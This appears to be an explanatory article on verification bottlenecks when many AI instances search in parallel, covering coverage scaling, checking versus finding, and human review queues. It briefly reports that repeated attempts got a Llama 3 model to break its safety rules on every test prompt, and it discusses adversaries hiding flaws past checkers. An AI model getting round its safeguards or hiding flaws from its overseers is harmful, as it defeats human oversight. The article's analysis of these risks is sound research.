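# Verification bottlenecks when many AI instances search in parallel

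## How parallel search works and where it can stall

Parallel search means running many copies of a trained model, called instances, at once on a single research or engineering problem. A thousand instances might each try to prove the same conjecture or search the same program for security flaws. Most attempts may fail, many repeat one another, and a few may be right. A person or program then has to find the right ones and pass them to whoever can use them.

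When searchers are this plentiful, progress may be limited by producing a correct solution, recognizing it among wrong ones, or getting it to the other searchers. Forecasts of AI progress depend on which of these is the limit, since AI that does AI research could multiply the number of researchers much faster than the means to check and combine their work. Human oversight depends on it too, because people do much of the checking and can't be copied. *The Verification Bottleneck*, a 2026 conference paper on AI in science, summarizes the worry as "discovery scales faster than verification."

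### Why copies are cheap

Training a model costs more than running an instance of it, but a company only has to train it once. According to the research group Epoch AI, frontier models commonly take tens of thousands of GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) to train, while a running instance needs only a few dozen. For example, if training takes 30,000 GPUs and each instance needs 30, the same hardware can afterwards run a thousand copies of the model.

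In 2025, Epoch AI roughly estimated how many human workers such copies would amount to. OpenAI's GPT-5 was then producing an estimated 19 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. Epoch AI divided this by the number of tokens that would match a person's day of work and got about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The interval is so wide partly because nobody knows how many of a model's tokens equal a day of human thought. The count also applies only to tasks the model can do at all. On those tasks, the copies cost much less than people. For example, an hour of debugging that costs $50 to $100 in an engineer's pay cost $1 to $10 in tokens.

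Copies also need no schooling. A new instance can start with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and working notes as the others, as Trammell (2026) observes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. But today's copies also share their biases, so they tend to overlook the same things. A factory that doubles its machines and workers can at least make twice as much, but a research effort that doubles its staff gains only if the newcomers do something different, because repeating a discovery is worth almost nothing.

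### From proposal to finished result

Each attempt produces a candidate, which is a proposed solution such as an answer, proof, program, design or hypothesis. The generator is the model or agent that produces candidates (an agent is a model that works through many steps and uses tools). The verifier is whatever evaluates them. It can be a test suite, a proof checker, a laboratory experiment, another AI model, a person or a majority vote among the candidates. Work passes through five stages, and the last feeds back into the first.

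| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | A problem and what the searchers already know about it | Candidates |
| Check | Candidates | Candidates with verdicts or scores |
| Select | Verdicts or scores | One candidate to submit or build on |
| Share | The selected candidate | The same result in the hands of other searchers |
| Build | Shared results | A better starting point, or a new problem |

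*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind project that went through all five. In early December 2025, the team ran an AI agent called Aletheia on 700 questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. A verifier inside the agent kept 212 of the responses. The team relied on this verifier because few experts can judge such proofs and each judgment takes them a long time, so the team could not have graded every response themselves.

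People then checked the remaining responses in two passes. Mathematicians mostly working outside their own specialty screened them quickly, and specialists examined those that passed. Twelve responses were too ambiguous to grade. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. The last step was the slowest: the team had to determine whether each solution was already in print and whether it addressed the intended problem. During that step, the number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five.

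The team held its results back until it had finished this work. In the meantime, other groups independently arrived at five of the thirteen results, a small example of how late sharing leads to duplicated work. The agent, together with a second Gemini system and human mathematicians, also generalized one of the new solutions, to Problem 1051, in a research paper.

### What makes a stage the bottleneck

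A bottleneck is the stage whose expansion raises total output. Expanding any other stage adds nothing, because candidates pile up in front of the slow stage or capacity sits idle behind it. Likewise, in Trammell's model of research, the effective size of a research effort depends on the scarcer of two things: raw inputs, such as researchers and chips, and the "parallelization technology" that lets them divide the work, coordinate it and put it back together. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do that in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds, and each round has to wait for the one before. The limit there is building on results, so more proposals or faster selection would not remove it.

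For a single problem, an identity separates the failures of generation from the failures of selection:

P(success) = P(a correct candidate exists) × P(it is selected, given that it exists)

The probability that a parallel search submits a correct candidate equals the probability that it generates at least one, multiplied by the probability that it then selects a correct one. This identity is exact because a system can submit a correct candidate only if it has one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) uses it to decide how to divide a fixed computing budget between generating candidates and checking them. More attempts can raise the first factor, called coverage. The second depends on the verifier, and real verifiers accept some wrong candidates and reject some right ones.

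*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from software projects. A single attempt solved 67.0% of the tasks. Eight attempts included at least one correct patch for 79.0%, and an AI selector that could not see the final tests picked a correct patch for 76.4%. The second factor, the selector's success rate on tasks with at least one correct patch, was therefore about 0.97. The bottleneck was generation, since a perfect selector would have gained only 2.6 points more, while none of the eight attempts solved the remaining 21% of tasks.

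The opposite happened with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an older and weaker model, on a set of 128 competition mathematics problems. Iyengar reports that coverage reached 98% with enough attempts, but the success rate from submitting the most common answer stayed near 43%. The second factor was therefore about 0.44. Better selection could have raised success by up to 55 points, while more attempts could have raised coverage by at most two.

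A better selector can also reduce the number of attempts needed. *TRACE* (Zhou, Xiong and Tan, 2026) describes a selector trained for agents that answer questions by searching through documents. A majority vote uses only the final answers, but this selector also uses the evidence each attempt retrieved, including whether separate attempts found the same passage. In one set of tests, using it to choose among 8 attempts came within 0.4 points of a majority vote over 64.

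But a larger pool does not by itself make the right candidate easier to recognize. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove this with a simple case in which exactly one of M options is bad and nothing reveals which. The generator picks each option with equal probability, so for large M nearly everything it proposes is good. Yet a selector cannot identify the bad option, no matter how many proposals it examines. It needs other information, such as the result of running the program or checking the proof.

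### A queue of candidates

Suppose that a thousand agents, working on many separate problems, produce 10,000 candidates a day between them. One percent are correct, and the checkers can handle 200 a day. Assume that the checkers never make a mistake but pick candidates at random. They confirm about 2 correct results a day, out of the 100 that exist. If G is the number of candidates produced per day, V the number the checkers can handle and q the correct share among those they check, then

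confirmed results per day = q × min(G, V)

| Case | Candidates per day (G) | Checks per day (V) | Correct share among those checked (q) | Confirmed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 200 | 1% | 2 |
| Twice the agents | 20,000 | 200 | 1% | 2 |
| Twice the checkers | 10,000 | 400 | 1% | 4 |
| A cheap filter before the checkers | 10,000 | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| No correct candidate | 10,000 | 200 | 0% | 0 |

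Doubling the agents adds 100 correct candidates a day to the unread pile but does not increase output. The filter multiplies output by twenty with the same agents and checkers by raising the correct share from 1% to 20%. To do this, it has to pass correct candidates about 25 times as often as wrong ones, for example by passing all 100 correct candidates and 400 of the 9,900 wrong ones.

With that filter in place, 500 candidates a day reach checkers who can take 200. Hiring more checkers keeps paying until they can take all 500, at which point they confirm 100 results a day. Beyond that, new checkers would have nothing to read, and only more or better candidates would raise output. The bottleneck has moved to generation. (If the filter ranks candidates instead of just passing or failing them, extra agents can help earlier, because the checkers can skim the top of a longer list.)

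The same arithmetic applies when all 10,000 candidates are attempts at one very hard problem. If each has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of being right, coverage for the day (the chance that at least one is right) is about 63%, but checkers who read 200 at random have only about a 2% chance of coming across a correct one.

In the table's last row, no correct candidate ever appears, so the checkers would confirm nothing even if they read all 10,000 candidates and the filter were flawless. Some software problems look like this. Iyengar counts 26 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified that none of 175 submitted AI systems had resolved. When correct candidates are very rare but possible, generating more of them can be enough to find one. The Llama model almost never solved 44 of its 128 mathematics problems, but its coverage eventually reached 98%, so it must have produced a correct answer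 at least once for nearly all of the 44.

### A queue in practice

The slow part of software security used to be finding flaws. It is now verifying, disclosing and patching them, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's progress report on its program to find vulnerabilities in important software with its Claude models. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic's public dashboard for its open-source scanning listed 37,966 candidates. Anthropic counts every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability as a candidate before anyone examines it (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about one in six, and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic calls independent human review "the rate limiting step."

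A filter would do little for this queue. About 94% of the reviewed findings were valid, so even a perfect filter would have few invalid ones to remove, and the number of confirmed flaws can grow only as fast as people review them. The 94% somewhat overstates the findings' quality. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German trade publication's check of the figures, it counts duplicates and flaws that a project's maintainers decline to fix as valid. The rate also covers only the sixth of the findings that have been reviewed.

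After a flaw is confirmed, maintainers still have to fix it. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to the maintainers of 680 projects, more than half of them without outside review, and maintainers had released fixes for 629. The security company VulnCheck puts the number of fixes at 217 because it counts only the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's own ledger, KIberblick explains. Reviewers are the bottleneck for confirming flaws, but adding more of them might only lengthen the maintainers' queue rather than get more software repaired. Anthropic wrote in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had already asked the company to slow down its reports.

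## When checking an answer is easier than finding one

Checkers can keep up with thousands of AI searchers only if checking a candidate takes much less work than finding a correct one. Many people expect that it does, since a hard puzzle can take an evening to solve and a minute to check. The mathematical version of this belief comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how much work it takes to solve problems.

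### What the class NP supports

A sudoku is a 9-by-9 grid with digits in some of its cells. The solver fills the rest so that each row, each column and each of the nine 3-by-3 boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9. A puzzle with 51 empty cells allows 9^51 ways of filling them, or about 5 × 10^48, and normally only one is right. To check a finished grid, you only have to look through its 27 rows, columns and boxes.

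Solvers use logic to skip nearly all of the wrong fillings, so a computer finishes an ordinary sudoku almost instantly. Larger puzzles can take much longer to solve than to check. Checking a grid of n cells takes about 3n look-ups, while the worst-case running time of every known solving method grows faster than any fixed power of n.

Complexity theorists call a yes-or-no problem "easy" if a computer can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of these problems. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check that quickly using a short piece of evidence called a certificate. For the question "does this sudoku have a solution?", the certificate is a completed grid. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a computer that can solve a problem quickly can check a "yes" answer without a certificate.

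Most researchers believe that NP contains problems outside P, but nobody has proved it. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that AI has not settled the question either. Sudoku is one of the hardest problems in NP. According to Scientific American's *Is All Math Solvable?*, a fast method for sudokus of any size would solve more than a thousand other problems and break the encryption that protects the digital economy.

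How much harder finding is than checking remains uncertain. 3SAT, a basic NP problem, asks whether some setting of n yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Theorists had long assumed that solving it takes exponential time. Scott Aaronson (2026) reported that an OpenAI model refuted this assumption in October 2026 with a method whose running time grows roughly like exp(n/√log n). The method has no practical effect, because Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it still tries every possibility on any problem with fewer than 2^131071 variables and conditions, which includes every problem that fits in a computer.

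Theory can also overstate how hard it is to find answers in practice, because it concerns the worst cases. Fortnow writes that, apart from code-breaking, researchers are running out of real-world problems that would need a proof of P = NP. If AI can find answers to most of the problems people care about, the remaining work is more likely to be checking them.

Some gaps between finding and checking don't depend on an unproved conjecture. Multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers (matrices) takes roughly n^2.25 arithmetic steps. OpenAI proved in November 2026 that this exponent is the best possible for arithmetic circuits, as Bill Gasarch recounts in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026). Checking a proposed product takes only about n² steps, using a test that Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s. The checker multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by the same random list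 of zeros and ones and compares the results. A wrong product passes one such test at most half the time, so it passes twenty with a probability below one in a million.

But NP contains only problems whose answers are easy to check. The theory therefore supports only the claim that, for these problems, checking an answer is no harder than finding one. It gives no reason to expect that a research problem picked at random has easily checked answers.

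Even for problems in NP, only a "yes" answer is guaranteed to have a short certificate. A completed grid proves that a sudoku has a solution, but nobody knows a comparably short way to prove that an arbitrary large sudoku has none. Similarly, a single crash proves that a program has a flaw, but proving that the program is free of flaws takes more than any single run.

### A task where finding is easier

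John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, made this argument about NP in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) and added a counterexample from outside NP. It is easy to write a program that halts, meaning that it finishes rather than running forever. A single line that prints "hello" is enough. But deciding whether an arbitrary program halts is uncomputable, meaning no program can do it correctly in every case.

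The standard proof is by contradiction. If such a program, H, existed, someone could write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H outputs. If H outputs "halts", D loops forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops. Either way H is wrong about D, so H can't exist.

The result rules out a checker that works for every program, but still allows one that works for many. For example, a program with no loops and no calls to itself obviously halts. The programming newsletter Computer Things explains that Rice's theorem, which generalizes the result, also rules out perfect bug finders, although a tool for particular kinds of programs and inputs may be possible.

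Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied to Wentworth that a checker doesn't have to settle doubtful cases. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and someone brings you one of 6.0000001 inches, you could buy precise instruments and debate what "tall" means, or you could ask for a taller pile. Likewise, if you ask for a program that halts and get one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic, you can reject it.

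This is a good policy when a parallel search produces more candidates than it needs. It does more harm when correct candidates are rare, because the checker rejects some of the few that exist.

Other commenters proposed that the producer supply evidence along with the candidate. This can make checking much easier, as it does for semiprimes, which are products of two primes. Another commenter had suggested semiprimes as a better example than halting programs of something easy to make but hard to check. Anyone can make one by multiplying two primes, but to confirm that a 600-digit number is a semiprime, a checker working alone would generally have to factor it, which takes far too long. If the producer supplies the two primes, the checker only has to multiply them and run a quick primality test on each.

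A checker in NP always receives a certificate, but Wentworth's checker had to work without one. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato similarly conclude in *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification* that discovering true statements about what a program does is harder than checking statements that someone supplies.

Wentworth answered that sending back doubtful cases doesn't help against an adversary, who will look for candidates that seem fine but aren't. The checker then has to be right about every candidate the adversary might choose. Wentworth argued that this is why writing secure software is easier than verifying that someone else's software is secure.

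Christiano accepted the point about arbitrary software but thought the checker could get help. Finding a hidden vulnerability may be very hard, but other AI systems could do it, and confirming what they find is usually easy. If their explanation is too hard to follow, they can demonstrate the flaw by attacking the program. Another commenter objected that this shows only that particular flaws exist, so after fixing every reported flaw, the team still doesn't know whether any remain.

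Christiano asked for examples of vulnerabilities that are hard to confirm even after someone has pointed them out. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such cases, so not having seen any is very weak evidence that they are rare. Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to notice, and looking in fields where the truth eventually comes out, such as software. Christiano also cited the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking code. Laypeople can usually recognize the trick quickly once someone points it out, so recognizing a deception can take much less work than inventing it. The contest is weak evidence about large systems, though, because its entries are small programs.

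### How Wentworth and Christiano differ

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth tried to trace many disagreements with Christiano to a single belief. Wentworth guessed that Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to check. If they are, people can safely delegate most work, including research on making AI safe, because they can reject whatever is bad.

Wentworth thinks the opposite is normal and gives household goods as an example. A chair, desk and screen may hold your neck at a bad angle, but you adjust without noticing and feel the pain only later. Even then, you have to investigate to find the cause. Since buyers don't notice such flaws in the shop, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. Wentworth expects similar flaws in most products and in delegated research.

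Several commenters thought this misrepresented Christiano. One observed that he treats hiring as difficult because it is hard to tell whether someone is good at a job. Another pointed out that his position requires only that checking be easier than finding, not that it be easy. For example, a refrigerator with hidden flaws is still worth buying if noticing the flaws would take less work than building a better one.

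In a parallel search, the total work of checking also depends on how many proposals the search produces. Suppose that finding a correct design takes 1,000 hours of work and checking a proposed one takes 100. Checking 10,000 proposals would then take a million hours. If AI generates the proposals and people check them, the people are the bottleneck.

Christiano argues mostly from everyday experience. In the comments on the halting example, he wrote that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit, and that people can tell whether software is useful to them without being able to write it. Wentworth objected that reviewers and investigators have easier jobs only because nobody expects them to catch everything. Christiano replied that delegation doesn't require catching everything, only a "meaningful probability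 of being caught."

That reply is convincing when errors do little harm or a dishonest producer has something to lose, but less convincing when a single missed error would be disastrous.

Christiano has also argued that checking is much easier than finding in nearly every area of research and development. For instance, confirming that a computer chip is good is easier than building it, provided you can run experiments on the chip. Judging a machine learning paper likewise takes more data than the paper usually contains, and judging software takes a chance to use it, a clear explanation and good tests. Someone has to supply these things for every candidate, and doing so is much of the work of checking.

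Wentworth's main reply is that people can't easily check every property that matters. Anyone can see that a chair has a backrest, but not whether sitting in it will hurt after a year. Buyers can easily outsource whatever they can easily check, so Wentworth concludes that an important property that is hard to check becomes the main bottleneck for the whole project. This fits software security, where AI systems now find crashes and suspected flaws faster than people can review them.

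For some tasks, nobody can write down what to check. Wentworth's example is choosing the refrigerator that best serves your long-term values. A commenter contrasted this with counting the solutions of a logical formula, which may take enormous computation but is precisely defined. Until someone defines "best", choosing a refrigerator isn't a computational problem, and faster computers and complexity theory can't help with it.

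### What makes a task easy to check

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei sorts tasks by how hard they are to check compared with how hard they are to solve. Sudoku and crosswords are much easier to check than to solve. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as computing it, and checking a data-processing program takes about as long as writing it if the checker has to read it line by line. A dietary hypothesis such as "eat only bison and broccoli" takes seconds to propose, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years.

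Wei also counts a website like Instagram as easy to check, because engineers take years to build it and any layperson can quickly see whether it works. But that check covers only what the layperson can see. A specialist would need much longer to find out whether the site protects its users' passwords, which is Wentworth's point about hidden properties.

Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable. They mostly don't fit the diet, but they do fit one problem that Google's AlphaEvolve system worked on, which was to find the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side 1.

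| Property | Packing eleven hexagons | A new diet |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good | Yes, a smaller outer hexagon is better | Partly, since people weigh health, cost and pleasure differently |
| Fast: a check takes seconds | Yes, a computer tests for overlaps | No, a trial takes years |
| Scalable: many checks can run at once | Yes, on more computers | Only with more participants |
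| Low noise: the check tracks real quality closely | Yes, the measurement is nearly exact | No, people differ and stray from the diet |
| Continuous reward: the check ranks solutions by how good they are | Yes, by size | Roughly, by average health |

Wei concludes from these properties that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and calls this the "verifier's law". Training by trial and error needs a signal that separates good attempts from bad ones, and a fast, accurate check provides many such signals. Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check.

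Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers proposed, and that nearly all popular benchmarks have the first four properties. But researchers seldom build benchmarks for tasks they can't easily score, so there are few hard-to-check tasks to compare with. The evidence supports the claim that easy checking helps AI solve tasks, but not the claim that AI's success is strictly proportional to how easy the checking is.

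The same properties matter when a trained model searches for an answer. AlphaEvolve generates many candidates, scores them automatically and builds on the best. It can do this thousands of times because the scoring is quick and reliable. A thousand agents proposing diets would have to wait for trials to show which diets worked.

### Who pays for easy checking

Some tasks are easy to check only because someone did the hard part beforehand. An answer key lets a grader mark a competition problem quickly, and a good set of tests lets a computer check a program without anyone reading the code. Wei describes this preparation as a way to increase the gap in difficulty between solving and checking, and notes that it sometimes helps only partly. A list of famous Dutch soccer players would confirm many answers to "name a Dutch soccer player", but a lesser-known name would still take some research to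 check.

If the preparation costs F and each check then costs c, the cost per candidate for N candidates is

cost per candidate = F/N + c

Suppose an engineer spends 100 hours writing tests that then take almost no time to run. With 10 candidate programs, that is 10 hours per program, so reading them would be quicker if each took an hour to read. With 10,000 candidates, it is 36 seconds per program. Preparation is therefore worth much more in a parallel search than in ordinary work, as long as the candidates all address the same problem. But if the tests miss a kind of error, they miss it in all 10,000 programs.

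Somebody still has to do the work that F measures. An answer key comes from whoever solved the problem first, such as the person who set the competition, so no key exists for an open research problem. Whoever writes a test suite doesn't need a solution but does need to know what the program should do, and working that out can take a lot of effort too. Wentworth argues in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that stating what you want in a formal verification language takes at least as much work as writing the code.

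The producer can also do extra work to make checking easier, by attaching evidence to each candidate, as in the semiprime example. Machine-checked proofs work this way too. The approach suits a search in which AI labor is plentiful and human attention is scarce.

### Three tasks under one name

"Verification" can mean confirming that a candidate is correct, finding the best of several candidates, or judging whether a result matters. These tasks can differ greatly in difficulty, even for the same candidate.

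| Task | A proof | A program | "Eat only bison and broccoli" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | Follow every step | Run tests, which can miss bugs | Run a trial for years |
| Which is best? | Compare length, clarity or the strength of the result | Time the programs on the same inputs | Run a trial large enough to tell diets apart |
| Does it matter? | Ask experts what it explains or makes possible | See whether people use it | Estimate how much health people would gain |

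Some proofs are nearly like sudokus, hard to find but easy to check. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved that Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions to an expected pattern in number theory, don't exist. Mathematicians had tried for decades, but the proof took eight pages, according to *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案* (2026) from the Chinese outlet 新智元. One mathematician wrote a 19-page explanation, and others shortened the argument to six pages and then five, which an expert can read in a few hours.

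Other proofs are so difficult that even specialists take them on trust. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow admits giving up on fully understanding several famous ones, including the original proof of the PCP theorem, a central result of complexity theory. Fortnow also recalls spending many hours as a student checking every step of another proof, but being unable to explain the intuition behind it when asked. A checker can confirm that a proof is correct without learning anything that would help with the next problem.

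Finding the best of several candidates is easy when a single number measures quality, as with the speed of a program. Showing that no better candidate exists is much harder, because the claim covers everything the search didn't produce. After OpenAI reached the exponent 2.25 for matrix multiplication, Gasarch expected that either someone would improve it or a month or so without improvement would suggest it was optimal. A proof of optimality "never occurred" to Gasarch, who had been thinking only about further candidates.

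Diets are hard to rank even when a trial can measure their effects, because the differences between them may be small. To detect a difference half as large with the same reliability, a trial needs about four times as many participants. Ranking a long list of similar diets could therefore take far more participants than testing whether each one has any benefit.

A correct result may still not matter. In the Google DeepMind project on Erdős's problems, most of the technically correct responses didn't answer what Erdős had meant to ask. A programmer who commented on Wentworth's 2024 post could review a colleague's finished code much faster than write it, but often couldn't tell whether it was the right feature to build until people had used it for a few months.

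It would take a long time to find out whether eating only bison and broccoli adds five years to the average life, but if it did, nobody would need an expert to explain why that matters. For proofs, by contrast, AI and proof checkers can make correctness easy to establish and leave people with more correct results than they can evaluate.

Universities already face this problem when they hire. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) explains that AI makes it easier to prove theorems and write papers, so hiring committees learn less from counting a candidate's papers than they used to. A group of theoretical computer scientists has proposed that committees consider at most three of each applicant's works from July 2026 onwards and test more thoroughly whether the applicant understands them.

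## What more attempts buy

Suppose that each attempt in a parallel search is correct with probability p, whatever happens in the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N. Coverage, the chance of avoiding this, is therefore

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 1%, coverage is 63% after 100 attempts, 95% after 300 and 99% after 500. In general, a search needs about 3/p attempts to reach 95%. While N is much smaller than 1/p, coverage is close to Np, so doubling the attempts nearly doubles the chance of success. Once N is several times 1/p, extra attempts add little coverage because the search has probably already found a correct answer.

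### Why real coverage grows more slowly

The formula applies to a single problem and can be badly wrong when p is an average over many problems. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attempts at the 128 mathematics problems are correct 27% of the time on average. If p were 27% for every problem, ten attempts would reach coverage of 1 − 0.73^10, or 96%. The measured coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

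Extra successes on easy problems can't make up for failures on hard ones. Suppose a model solves half of the problems 54% of the time and never solves the other half. Its average success rate is 27%, but ten attempts solve nearly all of the first half and none of the second, so coverage (the share of problems solved at least once) stops at 50%.

Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that putting the average p into the formula always gives an upper bound on coverage. The function (1 − p)^N curves upward as p varies, so by Jensen's inequality its average over many problems is at least as large as its value at the average p. For two or more attempts, the bound is exact only if all problems are equally hard.

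Bay and Yearick also checked whether attempts at the same problem affect each other. They used records of a small Llama model that made 256 attempts at each of 500 problems in five sessions. A problem's success rate hardly changed between sessions, and the correlation between attempts was about 0.0007 after accounting for difficulty. But two attempts at a randomly chosen problem tended to succeed or fail together, with a correlation of 0.40. Copies of a model fail together, even if they never communicate, because the same problems are hard for all of them.

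### The power law

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, made the first systematic measurements of coverage, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On a set of competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% with one attempt per problem and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, 250 attempts raised the coverage of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct from 15.9% to 56%. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt.

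Some of the gains in mathematics may be luck, because Brown and colleagues counted an attempt as correct if its final answer matched the key. On AIME, a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, random guessing would reach coverage above 99.9% after 10,000 guesses per problem. Code and formal proofs are much harder to get right by guessing.

For most models and tasks, Brown and colleagues found that coverage roughly followed

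−log(coverage) ≈ A × N^(−α)

where A and α are positive constants that depend on the model and the task. When coverage is high, the left side is close to the share of problems still unsolved, so that share shrinks as a power of N. The fit was only rough, and it was poor for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on formal proofs.

This was puzzling, because the chance of failing any single problem shrinks exponentially with N, which is much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attributed the slower decline to the spread of success rates across problems. After N attempts, a model has probably solved the problems whose success rate per attempt, p, is well above 1/N, and probably not those where p is well below it. So the unsolved share is roughly the share of problems with p below 1/N. If the share of problems with p below x is proportional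 to x^α for small x, the unsolved share is proportional to N^(−α).

Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions coverage follows a power law only if the success rates near zero are spread in this way. This explains an exception that other researchers found when they tried to get AI models to violate their safety rules. Repeated attempts against one Llama 3 model worked on every test prompt within the budget. Coverage rose faster than any power law because no prompt was nearly impossible.

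With an exponent of α, a search needs 2^(1/α) times as many attempts to halve the unsolved share, as Bay and Yearick point out. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) measured an exponent of 0.34 for a small Llama model on Python exercises. At that value, halving the unsolved share takes nearly 8 times as many attempts, and halving it twice takes about 59 times as many.

Meir and colleagues also showed that the order of attempts matters when there are many problems to solve. If a model keeps trying each problem until it solves it, and α is below 1, the number solved after t total attempts grows only like t^α, because the hard problems use up most of the attempts. If the model instead tries every unsolved problem once per round, the number solved grows in proportion to t for as long as untried problems remain. A failed attempt is evidence that a problem is hard, so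 it is better to try another one next. On SWE-bench Lite, working in rounds reached the same coverage with 17 to 36 times fewer attempts, though few people would use the alternative of never moving on from an unsolved problem. Rounds help with a large set of bugs, but they don't make any particular problem easier, so they don't help someone trying to prove a single conjecture.

Researchers have also studied how well a few attempts can predict the results of many. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) forecasts coverage at 10,000 attempts from dozens to hundreds of samples, but success rates below one in 10,000 were too low to measure in that study. Forecasts are also limited in principle, because after ten attempts a problem the model never solves usually looks the same as one it solves once in 10,000 tries. According to *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations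 Can Identify* (2026), testing more problems doesn't remove this ambiguity, since different mixes of difficulty can produce exactly the same results at ten attempts but different coverage at more attempts. Any forecast beyond the tested number of attempts therefore depends on an assumption about the hardest problems.

### Shared blind spots

Different models tend to find the same problems hard, so a second model might solve only some of the problems that copies of the first get stuck on. Iyengar reports a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on the 128 mathematics problems. On 38 of the problems, both models succeed less than 5% of the time. Mixing the two models raises success by 1.6 percentage points, compared with the 5 points expected if their failures were independent.

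The second model only has to be better at the problems the first one still fails, not better overall. Suppose a benchmark is half algebra and half geometry. Model A solves an algebra problem 60% of the time and a geometry problem 1% of the time, while model B's rates are 2% and 5%. With 20 attempts per problem, coverage is as follows.

| Attempts | Algebra | Geometry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
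| 20 by A | Nearly 100% | 18% | 59% |
| 10 by A and 10 by B | Nearly 100% | 46% | 73% |
| 20 by B | 33% | 64% | 49% |

Model B is about nine times worse on average, but giving it half the attempts raises coverage by 14 points. A model that solved 80% of algebra problems and 1% of geometry problems would add almost no coverage, since Model A already solves the algebra problems.

Iyengar proves the exact condition. Let p_A and p_B be the two models' success rates on a problem, and give each problem the weight w = (1 − p_A)^N, the probability that A still fails it after N attempts. With a perfect verifier and a fixed total number of attempts, giving some of them to B raises coverage if and only if

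average of w × log(1 − p_B) < average of w × log(1 − p_A)

Since log(1 − p) falls as p rises, this means B must do better than A on the problems with large weights. As N grows, the weight shifts to the hardest problems, so a model that isn't worth adding for five attempts may be worth adding for five thousand.

Even a large and varied pool of attempts can contain few or no correct solutions to some problems. On 67 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, fewer than 5% of the 175 submitted systems succeeded.

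### One long attempt or many short ones

Instead of making more attempts, a model can spend longer on one, test its ideas and learn from what fails. Let p(t) be the probability that a run of t tokens succeeds. If N independent runs share a budget of T tokens equally, then for a single problem

coverage = 1 − (1 − p(T/N))^N

Splitting a fixed token budget among more runs gives the search more chances, but each run is shorter and less likely to succeed. Suppose that one run of 10 million tokens succeeds half of the time and a run of 2 million succeeds 20% of the time. Five independent runs of 2 million then have a 67% chance of at least one success. But if a run needs at least 2 million tokens to finish the task, ten runs of 1 million will all fail.

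McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, using six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. The table gives average coverage at the largest budgets (5 million to 30 million tokens per task) and the total budget at which ten runs began to do better than one.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Ten runs do better from |
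|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million tokens |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software issues) | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million tokens |

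On the first two benchmarks, models answered questions without tools, so even a short run could produce a complete answer. On the other three, they wrote and ran code, often over many steps, and a short run could end before the work was done. These tasks need serial depth, a long chain of steps in which each depends on earlier results. The 2.8-point difference on FrontierMath is too small to mean much, because it is about a third of one problem on a 12-problem test.

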